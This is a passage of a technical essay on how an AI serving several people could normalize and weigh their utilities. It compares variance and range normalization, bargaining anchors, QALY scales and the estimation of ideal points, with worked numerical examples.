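This works when we merely describe one option in more detail. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that it doesn't work when a second, equally good way of doing something becomes available. The two together then have a higher prior probability than the original alone, so the variance over the available options can still change. Gustafsson also endorses Marcus Pivato's complaint that the measure is ad hoc, because its proponents give no reason for it except that it makes the theory work.

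Armstrong's remaining test involves facts that everyone agrees are irrelevant. Suppose an AI will face one of two situations, each with probability 1/2. Ana cares only about what it does in the first, and Ben only about the second. In each situation, one action is worth 10 to the person who cares and the other is worth 0. Ana's expected utility from a policy is either 5 or 0, so its standard deviation across policies is 2.5, and Ben's is the same.

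Suppose that in the first situation the AI also notices whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder or slightly bluer than expected, and that the two are equally likely. A policy can then specify one action for red and another for blue. There are eight policies instead of four, and half of them give Ana 2.5. The standard deviation of her utility across policies falls to 1.77, so variance normalization gives her preferences 41% more weight relative to Ben's than before. Her best and worst policies are still worth 5 and 0, so range normalization gives the same result as before.

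Armstrong considers this a big worry because it means we can't safely leave irrelevant details out of a model. A reference distribution could avoid the problem by excluding policies that respond to the star, but somebody would have to identify every irrelevant fact in advance, which would be a serious obstacle for an AI that observes millions of details.

### Decisions made one at a time

Normalizing each decision separately has another problem besides the cycles described earlier. Gustafsson shows that doing so, whether by range or by variance, can lead to a plan that is worse according to every theory under consideration.

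Suppose you divide your credence equally between two theories and will soon hear an argument that raises one of them to 60%. If it favors the first theory, you will choose between an action worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and a safe option worth 4 on both. If it favors the second, the action will instead be worth 1 on the first theory and 5 on the second. The less likely theory has more at stake in each case, but normalization treats the stakes as equal, so you choose the action both times. If the first theory is true, the argument has a 60% chance of favoring it, so your plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4. The same is true of the second theory. Always choosing the safe option would have given 4. Gustafsson also constructs a longer case in which the stakes don't depend on which theory the argument favors.

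Something similar can happen to a group, even without any change in credences. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo face three proposals. Each proposal gives two of them 1 and the third −3, and a different person gets the −3 each time. If we normalize each decision separately, the majority wins every time, and all three end up with −1. They would have been better off rejecting every proposal.

Gustafsson considers several replies:

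- Make a plan at the start and keep to it. This would mean ignoring new moral evidence, and it gives one moment a special status.
- Normalize over all possible options. Some theories set no limit to how good or bad an option can be, so their variance may be undefined.
- Use a fixed prior over possible options. It seems implausible that what you should do now depends on the probabilities you once had.
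- Normalize over all the plans available at the start. Your choice may then depend on options that you can no longer reach.

The first reply is more attractive for an AI acting on behalf of several people. Ana's weight doesn't depend on evidence that she is right, so the AI can keep to a plan without ignoring such evidence. An AI that chooses a complete policy also has a natural starting point. If it compares whole plans for the three proposals, everyone has the same variance, each proposal has a negative total, and it rejects all three. The drawback is that people's weights now depend on situations that may never arise.

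Gustafsson concludes that no method can avoid both problems without comparing values across theories. Any fixed exchange rate between theories, even an arbitrary one, avoids both. This supports keeping the scales constant but gives no reason to prefer one set of scales over another.

In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney looks for a rate of exchange between theories in their content. Suppose Clara is sure that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is too. If pleasure is valuable for the same reasons under both theories she considers, she can use a unit of pleasure as a common measure and ignore the range and the variance. This method is hard to extend to comparisons between people. Ana and Ben might both enjoy music, but that doesn't show that an hour of it is worth the same to each.

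### An early test in reinforcement learning

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, turned variance normalization into a training method for AI agents. For each moral theory, a small neural network learns the value of every action the agent could take next. This value includes the expected results of the agent's later actions. The agent then picks the action with the highest total of

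credence × (value − mean value) / standard deviation

where the variance is an average over the situations the agent encounters.

They compared this method with one they call Nash voting, in which each theory has a limited number of votes to cast over an episode and a separately trained network learns to cast them to the theory's advantage. They tested both methods on versions of the trolley problem set on a small grid. A runaway trolley is heading for between 1 and 10 people, and the agent can divert it toward one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes. Ecoffet and Lehman varied the number of people and the credence in each theory.

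| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent divert the trolley more often when more people are at risk? | Not in a single decision | Yes |
| Does it ever choose a compromise? | No | Yes |
| Does it ignore an added option that neither theory favors? | Yes | No |

The compromise test added a large man whom the agent could push onto the track. Pushing him was best on the utilitarian theory, doing nothing was best on the deontological one, and diverting the trolley toward two people was in between. Nash voting chose the option favored by whichever theory had more credence, while variance voting chose the middle option when the credences were similar. Nash voting did somewhat better when the agent expected a second trolley problem of unknown size, or when the networks had trained against unfamiliar opponents.

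The last test repeats the problem with Z. The agent could now also trigger a "doomsday" worth −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. It never did so, but the extra option often changed its decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. In a simplified version with a single decision and equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley if it threatens more than about 6 people, but adding doomsday raises that threshold to 32. Ecoffet and Lehman note that deleting doomsday would solve this case, but not one in which a third theory with a tiny credence favored doomsday.

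Another experiment revealed a problem specific to sequences of actions. The agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. Q-learning, a standard learning method, calculates each theory's values as if that theory would control all later actions. Agents trained this way often lied and then didn't push, even though another course of action was better on both theories. Ecoffet and Lehman's method, which calculates values from what the agent will actually do, avoided this mistake.

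Ecoffet and Lehman also constructed a case in which training can never settle. The agent chooses between two branches, and the situations it meets on each one affect the variances. Taking the first branch gives one theory a variance of 1,252 and the other 1,300, which is enough to make the second branch win. Taking the second branch makes the first one win. The agent keeps switching because its own behavior determines the reference distribution. Choosing each branch half the time would be stable, and they suggested a training method that they expected to find such mixtures.

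These were small demonstrations, with hand-written values and one training run for each variant. Later work on combining several reward models often standardizes scores separately for each prompt, which raises problems discussed in a later section. Ord, who helped propose variance normalization, has since helped develop an alternative that doesn't start from a common scale. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and recommend the option the parliament would choose.

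## Choosing the lower anchor

Z changes the decision under range normalization by moving the bottom of Ben's scale from 0 to −40, while the top stays at 10. We might therefore keep each person's best option as the top and look for a bottom that one terrible policy can't move. If we divide each person's utilities by

best − lower anchor

and add them up, four candidates give these results with Z on the list:

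| Lower anchor | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Weight of Ben's unit relative to Ana's | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst option | 0 | −40 | 0.20 | P |
| Average of the four policies | 4 | −6.25 | 0.37 | P |
| Worst efficient option | 0 | 0 | 1 | Q |
| Fallback | 0 | 0 | 1 | Q |

A shorter distance between the anchors gives a person more weight, so people gain if their own lower anchor rises or someone else's falls. The bargaining rules measure gains from the lower anchor and also leave nobody below it.

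### The worst option

We can find a person's worst option without knowing anything about history or power, and irrelevant details and duplicate policies don't affect it. But in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong doubts that the worst case should matter at all, since nobody intends to bring it about. Armstrong replied to the complaint about remote possibilities that the minimum is the expected utility of a policy, not the worst thing that could happen. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance hardly changes it. This reply helps less if the AI is powerful, because its worst policy for Ben is the one that aims at disaster, and it would probably succeed.

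The worst option is also unusually easy to exploit, because Ana gains just from having Z on the list, even if Ben doesn't believe it will ever happen.

### The worst efficient option

The nadir point lists the lowest utility each person gets from any efficient option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give a reason for using it. Abdullah, who runs a grant program, divides his credence between a utilitarian theory that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He receives four applications:

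| | All creatures | Only humans |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are not a serious contender, so it seems that they shouldn't affect the choice among the other options. But they do if Abdullah has equal credences and picks the option with the largest product of gains, measured from each theory's worst option. Disease eradication wins if the experiments are left out, but including them makes cash transfers win by 600 to 585. The theory on which the experiments are terrible then gets 10 instead of 15. Measuring from the nadir point avoids this, because the experiments are not efficient and so don't affect it.

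Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that one could also restrict range and variance normalization to efficient options, so this restriction is not a special advantage of bargaining rules.

This protection is easily lost, however. As we saw earlier, Z becomes efficient if Ana likes it even slightly better than P, so she can make it efficient by adding a small benefit for herself. Z would also become efficient if it were a third person's favorite policy. In a large population, almost any option will be somebody's favorite, so the nadir may be little better than the worst option.

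### Why payoff tables can mislead

The nadir is also hard to compute. Engineers have the same problem when a design has to meet several goals at once, where each goal plays the role of a person. *Nadir Values* (Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl, 2000) describes a common shortcut called the payoff table. For each goal, we find the option that does best on it and record how that option does on the other goals. The worst figure recorded for each goal is the estimate of its nadir.

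For Ana and Ben, the table contains P and R and gives the correct estimates, 0 and 0. With two people, the shortcut always works if we break ties in the other person's favor. Among efficient options, any gain for Ana is a loss for Ben, so his worst efficient option is the one she likes best. If Z were worth exactly 10 to Ana, it would tie with P for her, and without the tie-breaking rule the table might record −40 for Ben.

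With three people, Ben's worst efficient option may be a compromise between the other two. If it is nobody's favorite, it never enters the table. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl give an example about ways to connect the points of a network, each with three costs to keep low:

| | First cost | Second cost | Third cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on first cost | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Best on second cost | 11 | 3 | 6 |
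| Best on third cost | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Payoff-table estimate | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| True nadir | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Worst over all options | 11 | 9 | 8 |

The table misses a network with costs of 6, 8 and 3, which does fairly well on the first and third costs but badly on the second. Another efficient network, with costs of 7, 3 and 7, ties with one in the table on the second cost. If the search finds that one instead, the estimated nadir for the first cost falls from 11 to 7. The distance from best to nadir then shrinks from 7 to 3, so normalization would give the first cost 2.3 times as much weight as it should have.

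In general, the error can be arbitrarily large in either direction. *A Heuristic for Estimating Nadir Criterion Values in Multiple Objective Linear Programming* calls the minimums in payoff tables "unreliable".

Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl's exact method for three goals leaves out one goal at a time and finds every efficient option for the other two. After we remove any options that are inefficient when all three goals are considered together, the worst remaining figure for each goal gives the true nadir. The method finds the missing network because that network is efficient when only the first and third costs count.

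Zheng and Wang's *Boundary Decomposition for Finding Nadir Objective Vector in Multi-Objective Discrete Optimization* (2025) gives an exact algorithm for any number of goals. The algorithm runs a separate search for each goal, repeatedly solving single-objective problems and discarding regions that can't contain a worse efficient result. It was faster overall than earlier exact methods on 720 test problems. But each search space has one dimension for every other goal, so an AI serving a thousand people would need to run a thousand searches, each in 999 dimensions.

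### The average over policies

Armstrong prefers to set the lower anchor at each person's average utility across policies, which is what they would expect if the AI picked a policy at random. In Armstrong's view, an agent's job is to move the outcome from random to best. Armstrong sees no comparable meaning in the distance from the worst policy to the average.

Adding Z changes the average utility less than it changes the worst. If Z has probability ε and the other three policies share the rest equally, the distance from mean to best is 5 + 45ε for Ben and 4.67 + 5.33ε for Ana. Q wins as long as ε is below about 2.2%, compared with about 0.5% under variance normalization. Someone still has to choose the probabilities.

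This method passes only one of Armstrong's three tests, the one about irrelevant facts. In the earlier example with light from a distant star, Ana's mean stays at 2.5 and her best at 5, however many policies respond to the color. But duplicating a policy can change the winner. With the milder version of Z, worth −4 to Ben, Q wins narrowly, but listing Z twice makes P win.

The method also fails the mirror-image test. Reversing Ana's preferences over P, Q and R raises her distance from 4.67 to 5.33, which reduces her weight by an eighth. The effect can be much larger with 100 policies. If Ana values 99 of them at 10 and the last at 0, while Ben values only the last at 10 and the rest at 0, Ana's mean is 0.1 below her best and Ben's is 9.9 below his. A unit of her utility therefore counts 99 times as much as a unit of his, and it would take 100 people like Ben to outvote her. Anyone who wants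 to block a policy thus has a reason to claim that they value all the others highly.

### The fallback and the status quo

The status quo can differ from the disagreement point. For example, the AI might already be running, but its developer would switch it off if the negotiation failed.

The disagreement point has a practical justification, because Ana has no reason to accept less utility than she can get by refusing to agree. Z affects the disagreement point only if Z is what would happen without an agreement. But this justification applies to people who really negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that when the parties are moral theories, there may be no fact about what would happen without agreement. The same is true when an AI acts for people who never meet. Its developer then has to specify a fallback, perhaps "doing nothing", and can influence the result through that choice.

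A more serious objection is that a person's fallback depends on the power they already have. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that a party that stands to gain little from agreement has a stronger bargaining position. Suppose Ben owns the computer the AI runs on, so his fallback is worth 4 instead of 0. The distance from his fallback to his best option is now 6, while Ana's is still 10. The totals are 1 for P, 1.43 for Q and 1.67 for R, so R is chosen, which gives Ben everything he wants and Ana nothing. If we follow Nalebuff and ignore options that the other person would reject, Ana's distance shrinks to 6.8 and Q has the highest total again.

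Desperation has the opposite effect. If Ana would starve without an agreement, her lower anchor falls and her preferences count for less. She also has more to gain from any agreement, but that hardly seems a reason to give her less say over which agreement they reach.

Using the status quo as the lower anchor can make an unequal situation worse. Suppose the AI currently follows P with probability 0.9 and R otherwise, which gives Ana 9 and Ben 1. Ana is 1 short of her best and Ben is 9 short, so her unit counts nine times as much as his. P therefore wins, and Ana gets the last unit. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed scaling from the actual outcome to the best one, then realized that making a party better off would increase its weight. If we measure from the policy the AI ends up following, whichever of P or R it follows comes out as the best choice, because the person who already has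 their best outcome gets unlimited weight.

Bargaining rules would at least let Ben keep his 1, but they would also let Ana keep her 9, even if she got it unfairly.

Threats can move the fallback as well. Suppose Ana can arrange, at no cost to herself, for Ben to end up at −10 if they fail to agree. The utilities of Ana and Ben change as follows:

| Rule | Without the threat | With the threat |
|---|---|---|
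| Highest total, scaled from the fallback | 6 and 5 | 10 and 0 |
| Nash's solution | 6 and 5 | 9 and 1.25 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 5.45 and 5.45 | 6.92 and 3.85 |

Even if carrying out the threat would leave Ana at −2, she would still gain, because Nash's solution would then give her 8. Unlike the mere possibility of Z, the threat works only if it would really be carried out. An AI could ignore threats and measure from what would have happened without them, but someone would then have to decide what counts as a threat.

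### Choosing the disagreement outcome

A rule can also choose the lower anchor along with the agreement. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, starts with a set of options and no given fallback. The rule picks an agreement and a reference point that maximize the product of people's gains from moving from the reference point to the agreement. Vartiainen showed that this is the only rule that satisfies versions of Nash's axioms adapted to pairs of outcomes.

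For P, Q and R, the agreement is Q, and the reference point is a lottery with a 55% chance of P and a 45% chance of R. Q gives each person 0.5 more than the lottery does. History and property no longer matter, because the rule uses only the options, but this brings back the problem with Z. When we add Z, the largest product is 400, with P as the agreement and Z as the reference point, which is the same result as if we had used the worst option.

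Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2011) extend the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in a similar way in *Bargaining with endogenous disagreement*. Their rule also selects a pair, a compromise and a disagreement outcome, and they identify a large class of problems for which there is only one such pair. In the working-paper version, the disagreement outcome is what happens if people don't accept the compromise. The published version allows other interpretations, including that the disagreement outcome is only a reference point for judging the compromise.

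The choice of interpretation matters a great deal for an AI. A reference point is only a number in a calculation, but if the AI has to carry out the disagreement outcome whenever somebody refuses the compromise, the developer must be willing to let that outcome happen. With Vartiainen's rule, the developer would have to commit the AI to following Z if Ben refused.

People could also choose their own reference points. *Endogenous reference points in bargaining* models two people who do this strategically, knowing that negotiations may fail and that, if they don't, an arbitrator will take the reference points into account. This way nobody else has to choose the anchor, but people have another opportunity to act strategically.

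A simpler way to set aside existing power is to give people equal starting positions. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) gives each moral theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to its credence, then lets the theories bargain. The natural counterpart for people would be equal shares. If Ana and Ben each start with half the use of the piano and half of the bicycle, each has a starting utility of 5. From there, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give Ana about 5.50 and Ben about 5.42.

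At Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's "random dictator" point, each party's favorite option has a probability equal to that party's credence. This point is also worth 5 each to Ana and Ben. But if Z were Ana's favorite, a coin toss between Z and Ben's favorite would give Ben −15. Equal shares avoid this, as long as nobody can use their share to hurt someone else.

### Death as zero

Health economists have used a fixed lower anchor for half a century. To compare treatments, they count quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which are the years a person spends in a health state multiplied by the value of that state. Full health has a value of 1 and being dead has a value of 0. In the time trade-off, a common method for valuing other states, researchers ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in some worse state. An answer of seven gives that state a value of 0.7.

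*Drop Dead* (Sampson, Parkin and Devlin, 2020) traces the scale with death at zero to work in 1972 by George Torrance and colleagues, who called their choice of anchors arbitrary and made it for convenience. They also suggested that some states might be worse than being dead and have negative values, so death is an anchor but not the bottom of the scale, and values have no obvious lower limit.

In an influential 1995 British study, the design of the questions set the limit. They covered ten years, and the shortest time a person could choose was three months. If someone thinks that three months in a terrible state would cancel out 117 months in full health, the state's value is −39, because 3 × (−39) + 117 = 0. The researchers rescaled the negative values so that the lowest possible value was −1. A later study for England instead treated −1 as meaning −1 or lower. Sampson and colleagues call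 the judgments behind these two approaches arbitrary and contradictory.

The choice of lower anchor can affect which treatments get priority. Suppose nine people value a state at 0.2 and a tenth person values it at −3.9. One simple way to rescale is to divide negative values by 39.

| Treatment of negative values | Average value | Gain from a year of full health instead |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | −0.21 | 1.21 |
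| Cut them off at −1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Divide them by 39 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

A health service may have to choose between curing one patient of this condition for a year and giving another patient an extra year in full health, which is worth 1. It should choose the cure only if it leaves the negative values unadjusted, and one person's answer is enough to reverse that decision.

Researchers who agree on how to treat negative values can still get different results. *The Impact of Different DCE-Based Approaches When Anchoring Utility Scores* compares four ways of placing survey choices on the scale from dead to full health. All four ranked the health states in the same order, but they gave different sizes for the losses from ill health. Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2020), in *Anchoring Latent Scale Values for the EQ-5D-Y at 0 = Dead*, found that the worst state on a standard questionnaire tended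 to have a negative value when people imagined an adult in it, but a value closer to 0 when they imagined a child. Taken at face value, this makes curing an adult of that state worth more than curing a child.

People's attitudes to death vary for reasons that have little to do with health, such as religion and views on euthanasia, so a shared anchor at death can be less fair than it seems. Someone who would refuse to give up any length of life for better health values every state at 1, so has no influence over which illnesses matter most. Many people also misunderstand the questions. Sampson and colleagues cite a study in which more than 40% of respondents didn't realize that a ten-year question implied a shorter life. They also cite a review in which 36 of 66 valuation studies excluded answers because of how people had responded to the dead state.

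Sampson and colleagues propose dropping death from the valuation questions, an argument they repeated in *Is anchoring at 'dead' a theoretical requirement for health state valuation?* (2024). They consider other anchors, including unconsciousness, sleep and the worst state that a questionnaire can describe. Dead people would still accumulate no QALYs, because they live no further years. Sampson and colleagues argue that the zero on the scale for health states can be arbitrary, since decisions depend on gains in QALYs.

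That is right for treatments that don't change how long anyone lives, because moving the zero then cancels out, but it doesn't cancel out when lifetimes differ. Suppose the worst state has a value of −0.5 on the usual scale and we move it to 0, keeping full health at 1. A state that used to be worth 0.25 is now worth 0.5. On the usual scale, two extra years in that state are worth 0.5, which is less than the 0.75 gained by curing someone of it for a year. On the new scale, the two extra years are worth 1 and the year's cure only 0.5. A health service that has to choose between extending lives and improving them therefore needs some view of which states are no better than being dead.

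### A poverty line instead of a worst case

The proposal by Fleurbaey and Zuber to equalize utilities and small gains at a poverty line avoids extremes altogether. If z is the level of consumption at the line, they replace each person's utility function u with

(u(x) − u(z)) / u′(z)

where x is the person's consumption and u′(z) is the extra utility from a little more consumption at the poverty line. We can think of this as the 0-to-1 scale with the two anchors moved so close together that they meet.

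Matthew Adler has proposed a different use of the poverty line, with 0 at the worst outcome and 1 at the line. To compare the methods, we can return to the risk-neutral person and the cautious one with square-root utility, whose consumption ranges from 0 to 100, and put the poverty line at 36. The cautious person has 30, just below the line, and the risk-neutral person has 37, just above it. A little extra consumption adds to their utilities at these rates:

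| Scale | Cautious person at 30 | Risk-neutral person at 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 at the worst, 1 at the best | 0.0091 | 0.0100 |
| 0 at the worst, 1 at the poverty line | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| Equal slopes at the poverty line | 1.10 | 1.00 |

Only the last scale gives priority to the person in poverty. Fleurbaey and Zuber assumed that nobody likes risk, that the group ranks prospects by expected utility and respects unanimous preferences, and that a transfer from someone above the poverty line to someone below it never makes things worse, as long as neither crosses the line. They proved that the group must then add up utilities scaled to have equal slopes at the poverty line. They also proved that a stronger principle, that every transfer from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement, conflicts with the other conditions when people's attitudes to risk differ.

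A second theorem supports the same scale without assuming that everyone dislikes risk. Its first condition replaces the poverty line with a critical level of consumption. There must be some level at which adding a person to a population already at that level is neither good nor bad. The second condition is that, when everyone faces the same risk, replacing a more cautious member of the population with a less cautious one leaves the population at least as well off.

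The method also limits inequality. Nobody ends up above the line unless there is enough to bring everyone up to it, in which case nobody ends up below it. With either of the other two scales, some combinations of preferences make it best to give almost everything to one person.

Neither a policy like Z nor a threat can move this anchor, but the method gives lower priority to more cautious people above the poverty line. If illness makes people more cautious, the method implies that health costs should be only partly insured for those above the line and more than fully compensated for those below it. Fleurbaey and Zuber acknowledge that penalizing sick people in this way is controversial.

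The method also resembles the earlier proposal to treat a dollar as equally valuable on everyone's scale, except that it compares people at the same level of consumption instead of at their current levels. It therefore faces the same objection, that someone who cared very little about consumption would get an enormous weight. To apply it to Ana and Ben, we would need to know how much consumption each of them finds as good as P, as Q and as R. We can't get this from the table of utilities or from their choices between gambles over the three policies.

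## Estimating the ideal point by optimization

Whichever lower anchor we choose, range normalization and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also require the highest expected utility each person could get. With three policies, we can read it from a table. When an AI could follow 10^30 policies, the usual method is to optimize for one person at a time. The AI first plans or trains as if only Ana mattered, and we record the expected utility it reaches for her. Then we repeat the process for Ben. The two results are our estimate of the ideal point, which the AI then uses to optimize for both people together.

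Estimating the ideal point takes more computation as the number of people grows. *Multi-condition multi-objective optimization using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) describes this as a difficulty, because each objective needs its own optimization before the main one can begin. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) removes the separate stage by learning each objective's best policy alongside the compromise policy, but this still requires learning one extra policy per objective.

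The search may also need a constraint. Like Kıbrıs, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) counts only outcomes that leave nobody below the fallback. The AI must then maximize Ana's utility while keeping Ben at or above his fallback, so a mistake about Ben's utilities can also distort its estimate of Ana's ideal.

### Three sources of error

An incomplete search underestimates the ideal. No policy can give Ben more than his true maximum, so the utility he gets from the best policy the AI has found is only a lower bound on his ideal. The size of the error depends on how hard his wishes are to satisfy. If Ana wants a tidy inbox and Ben wants a cure for a rare disease, the same amount of computing may find a nearly optimal policy for her but not for him.

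Errors in the utility estimates can make the estimated ideal point too high. Suppose the AI is choosing among 100 policies, one worth 10 to Ben and the rest worth 9, and it estimates each policy's utility with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 11.5 on average, because it usually belongs to a policy with a large positive error. Van Hasselt (2013) proves in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that the highest of several unbiased estimates is never too low on average, and that it is too high on average whenever a truly best policy might not get the highest estimate.

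We can avoid overestimating by using half of the data to choose the policy and the other half to measure its utility. But half the data gives noisier estimates, so in this example we would choose the best policy only about 5% of the time, and the average result would be 9.05. If all 100 policies were worth 10, splitting the data would give the right answer on average, while taking the highest estimate would give 12.5 on average. So the better method depends on the utilities we are trying to find. According to van Hasselt, for most families of distributions that matter in practice, no method is unbiased in every case.

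Van Hasselt cites an experiment by Varma and Simon in which a classifier's true error rate was 50%. The best of the many settings they tried appeared to have an error rate of 41.7%, while a method that kept the choice and the measurement separate gave 54.2%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Q-Learning* (2020) describes a compromise that averages all the estimates, weighting each by the probability that it is the highest. Its bias lies between those of the other two methods.

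For a policy found by optimization, a simple precaution is to run the finished policy again and average the new results, instead of relying on the value the AI estimated during training.

The third error comes from the AI's model of the person. An AI usually can't observe Ben's utility, so it relies on a reward model, a trained model that scores outputs as a stand-in for human judgment. Suppose Ben's true utilities for the policies follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and the model's errors are independent of them, with mean 0 and the same standard deviation. These are the average results of choosing the policy with the highest score:

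| Policies searched | Model's score for its favorite | True utility of that policy | True utility of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 10.4 | 7.7 | 8.9 |

The recorded ideal is too high even though the search missed nothing, and searching more policies widens the gap between the score and the true value. Running the policy again doesn't help, because the model's error is the same each time. The AI needs new judgments from Ben about the policies the search found.

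### The two rules err in opposite directions

Suppose the search for Ben's ideal stops at 6 when it is actually 10. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then moves toward Ana, giving her about 6.76 and Ben 4.05, just as it did when his ideal really fell to 6. This is 1.4 less than Ben would get with the correct ideal. The same error helps Ben under relative utilitarianism, which gives him more weight because it divides his utilities by 6 instead of 10. His favorite policy, R, then wins with a total of 1.67 against 1.43 for Q.

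| Estimate of Ben's ideal | Kalai–Smorodinsky utilities (Ana, Ben) | Relative utilitarianism picks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.76, 4.05 | R |
| 9 | 5.77, 5.19 | Q |
| 10 (correct) | 5.45, 5.45 | Q |
| 12 | 4.92, 5.90 | Q |
| 15 | 4.29, 6.43 | P |

Relative utilitarianism still picks Q if the estimate is between 8.33 and 12.5, but outside that range one person loses everything. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution shifts slightly with every error in the estimate.

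If both searches fell short by the same proportion, neither rule's choice would change, because the fallback is worth 0 to both people and only the ratio of the ideals matters. The choice can change if one search falls short by a larger proportion than the other. People whose wishes are hard to satisfy will tend to get too much weight under relative utilitarianism and too little utility under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A developer who wanted to favor Ana could also search less thoroughly for her ideal under the first rule, or for Ben's under the second.

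Under relative utilitarianism, the AI can sometimes detect that an ideal is too low. When the final optimization finds R, Ben's score for it is 1.67, although no score should exceed 1. The AI can then raise his ideal to 10 and start again, and Q wins. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Ben gets 4.05, which is below his supposed maximum of 6, so the AI sees no sign of the error and has no reason to look for anything near R. Under either rule, the AI gets no warning when an ideal is too high.

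### Sampling policies at random

Instead of optimizing, we could draw policies at random and keep the best one for each person. How well this works depends on how common good policies are. If Ben's utilities follow a uniform distribution from 0 to 10, the chance that n draws all fall below x is (x/10)^n, and the highest draw averages 10n/(n + 1). If they follow a normal distribution, the highest draw averages at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, a bound that grows very slowly with n.

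| Draws | Uniform from 0 to 10 | Normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.09 | 6.54 |
| 100 | 9.90 | 7.51 |
| 1,000 | 9.99 | 8.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.00 | 9.86 |

The normal distribution often fits better, because a policy's utility tends to be the sum of many separate effects. In the earlier example with 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of a million random sets of answers gets only about 74 right. Finding the perfect set at random would take about 10^30 draws. But an AI that changes one answer at a time and keeps every improvement will find it after 100 comparisons.

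Sampling can also unintentionally turn range normalization into variance normalization. If everyone's utilities are roughly normal and we draw a thousand policies, each person's sampled range is about 6.5 standard deviations, so equalizing the sampled ranges also roughly equalizes the variances. The result is different for someone like Ben in that example, who cares about only one of the questions. The sample captures his full range but only about 32 of the 100 points in everyone else's, so it would take about 33 people to outvote him on his question, compared with more than 100 under true range normalization and 11 under variance normalization.

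Unequal numbers of draws also cause bias. If we have tried 1,000 policies for Ana and 200 for Ben, we should estimate how good the best of 200 would have been for her. One way is to average the highest value over every group of 200 in her sample. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), which is about reporting the best result from repeated machine-learning trials, shows that this estimate is unbiased. A common alternative lets the same draw appear more than once in a group, which makes the estimate too low on average. With draws of 0, 5 and 10 and groups of two, the first method gives 8.33 and the second 7.22.

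Estimating what lies beyond the sample requires an assumption about how quickly policies thin out near the top. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, offers one approach. Suppose the share of policies within a small distance x of the ideal is proportional to x^a. In a large sample, the average distance from the best draw to the ideal is then a times the average gap between the best two draws, which suggests the estimate

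best + a × (best − second best)

For a uniform distribution, a is 1, so if the best two draws are 9 and 8, we would put the ideal at 10. If a were 3, we would put it at 12. Few draws land near the top, so the sample gives us little evidence about which value of a is right. The formula can also fail badly when no draw comes close to the ideal. If we drew a thousand random sets of answers to the 100 questions and set a to 1, we would estimate the maximum at about 67.5.

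A variance is easier to estimate by sampling because every draw contributes to the estimate. If utilities are normally distributed, the typical error in a standard deviation estimated from n draws is 1/√(2n) of the true value, regardless of the number of policies.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers who train language models on human preferences often limit the optimization by subtracting a penalty when the new policy departs from a reference policy, such as the model before this stage of training. This helps with the third error if the reward model is more reliable for familiar outputs than for strange ones. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) gives each preference its own objective with such a penalty, while *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) subtracts a single penalty from the weighted sum of rewards and allows any measure of departure.

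The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the new policy chooses option y with probability π(y) and the reference policy chooses it with probability π₀(y), the divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's choices. Optimizing for one person then means maximizing

E_π[u] − β · E_π[log(π/π₀)]

where E_π is an average over the new policy's choices and β sets the strength of the penalty. We can find the maximum exactly:

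1. Let M be the average of exp(u/β) over the reference policy's choices.
2. Define a new policy π* by π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(u(y)/β) / M. Dividing by M makes its probabilities add up to 1.
3. Rearranging gives u(y) = β log M + β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)). If we substitute this for u, the objective becomes β log M − β · E_π[log(π/π*)].
4. The last average is the divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are the same. So π* is the best policy.

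The penalized ideal is therefore β log M, or

β log E[exp(u/β)]

with the average taken over the reference policy's choices. If the reference policy chooses P, Q and R equally often, the results are:

| β | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.92 | 8.91 |
| 5 | 6.81 | 6.54 |
| Very large | 5.33 | 5 |

As the penalty grows, the ideal falls from the person's maximum to the average utility of the reference policy.

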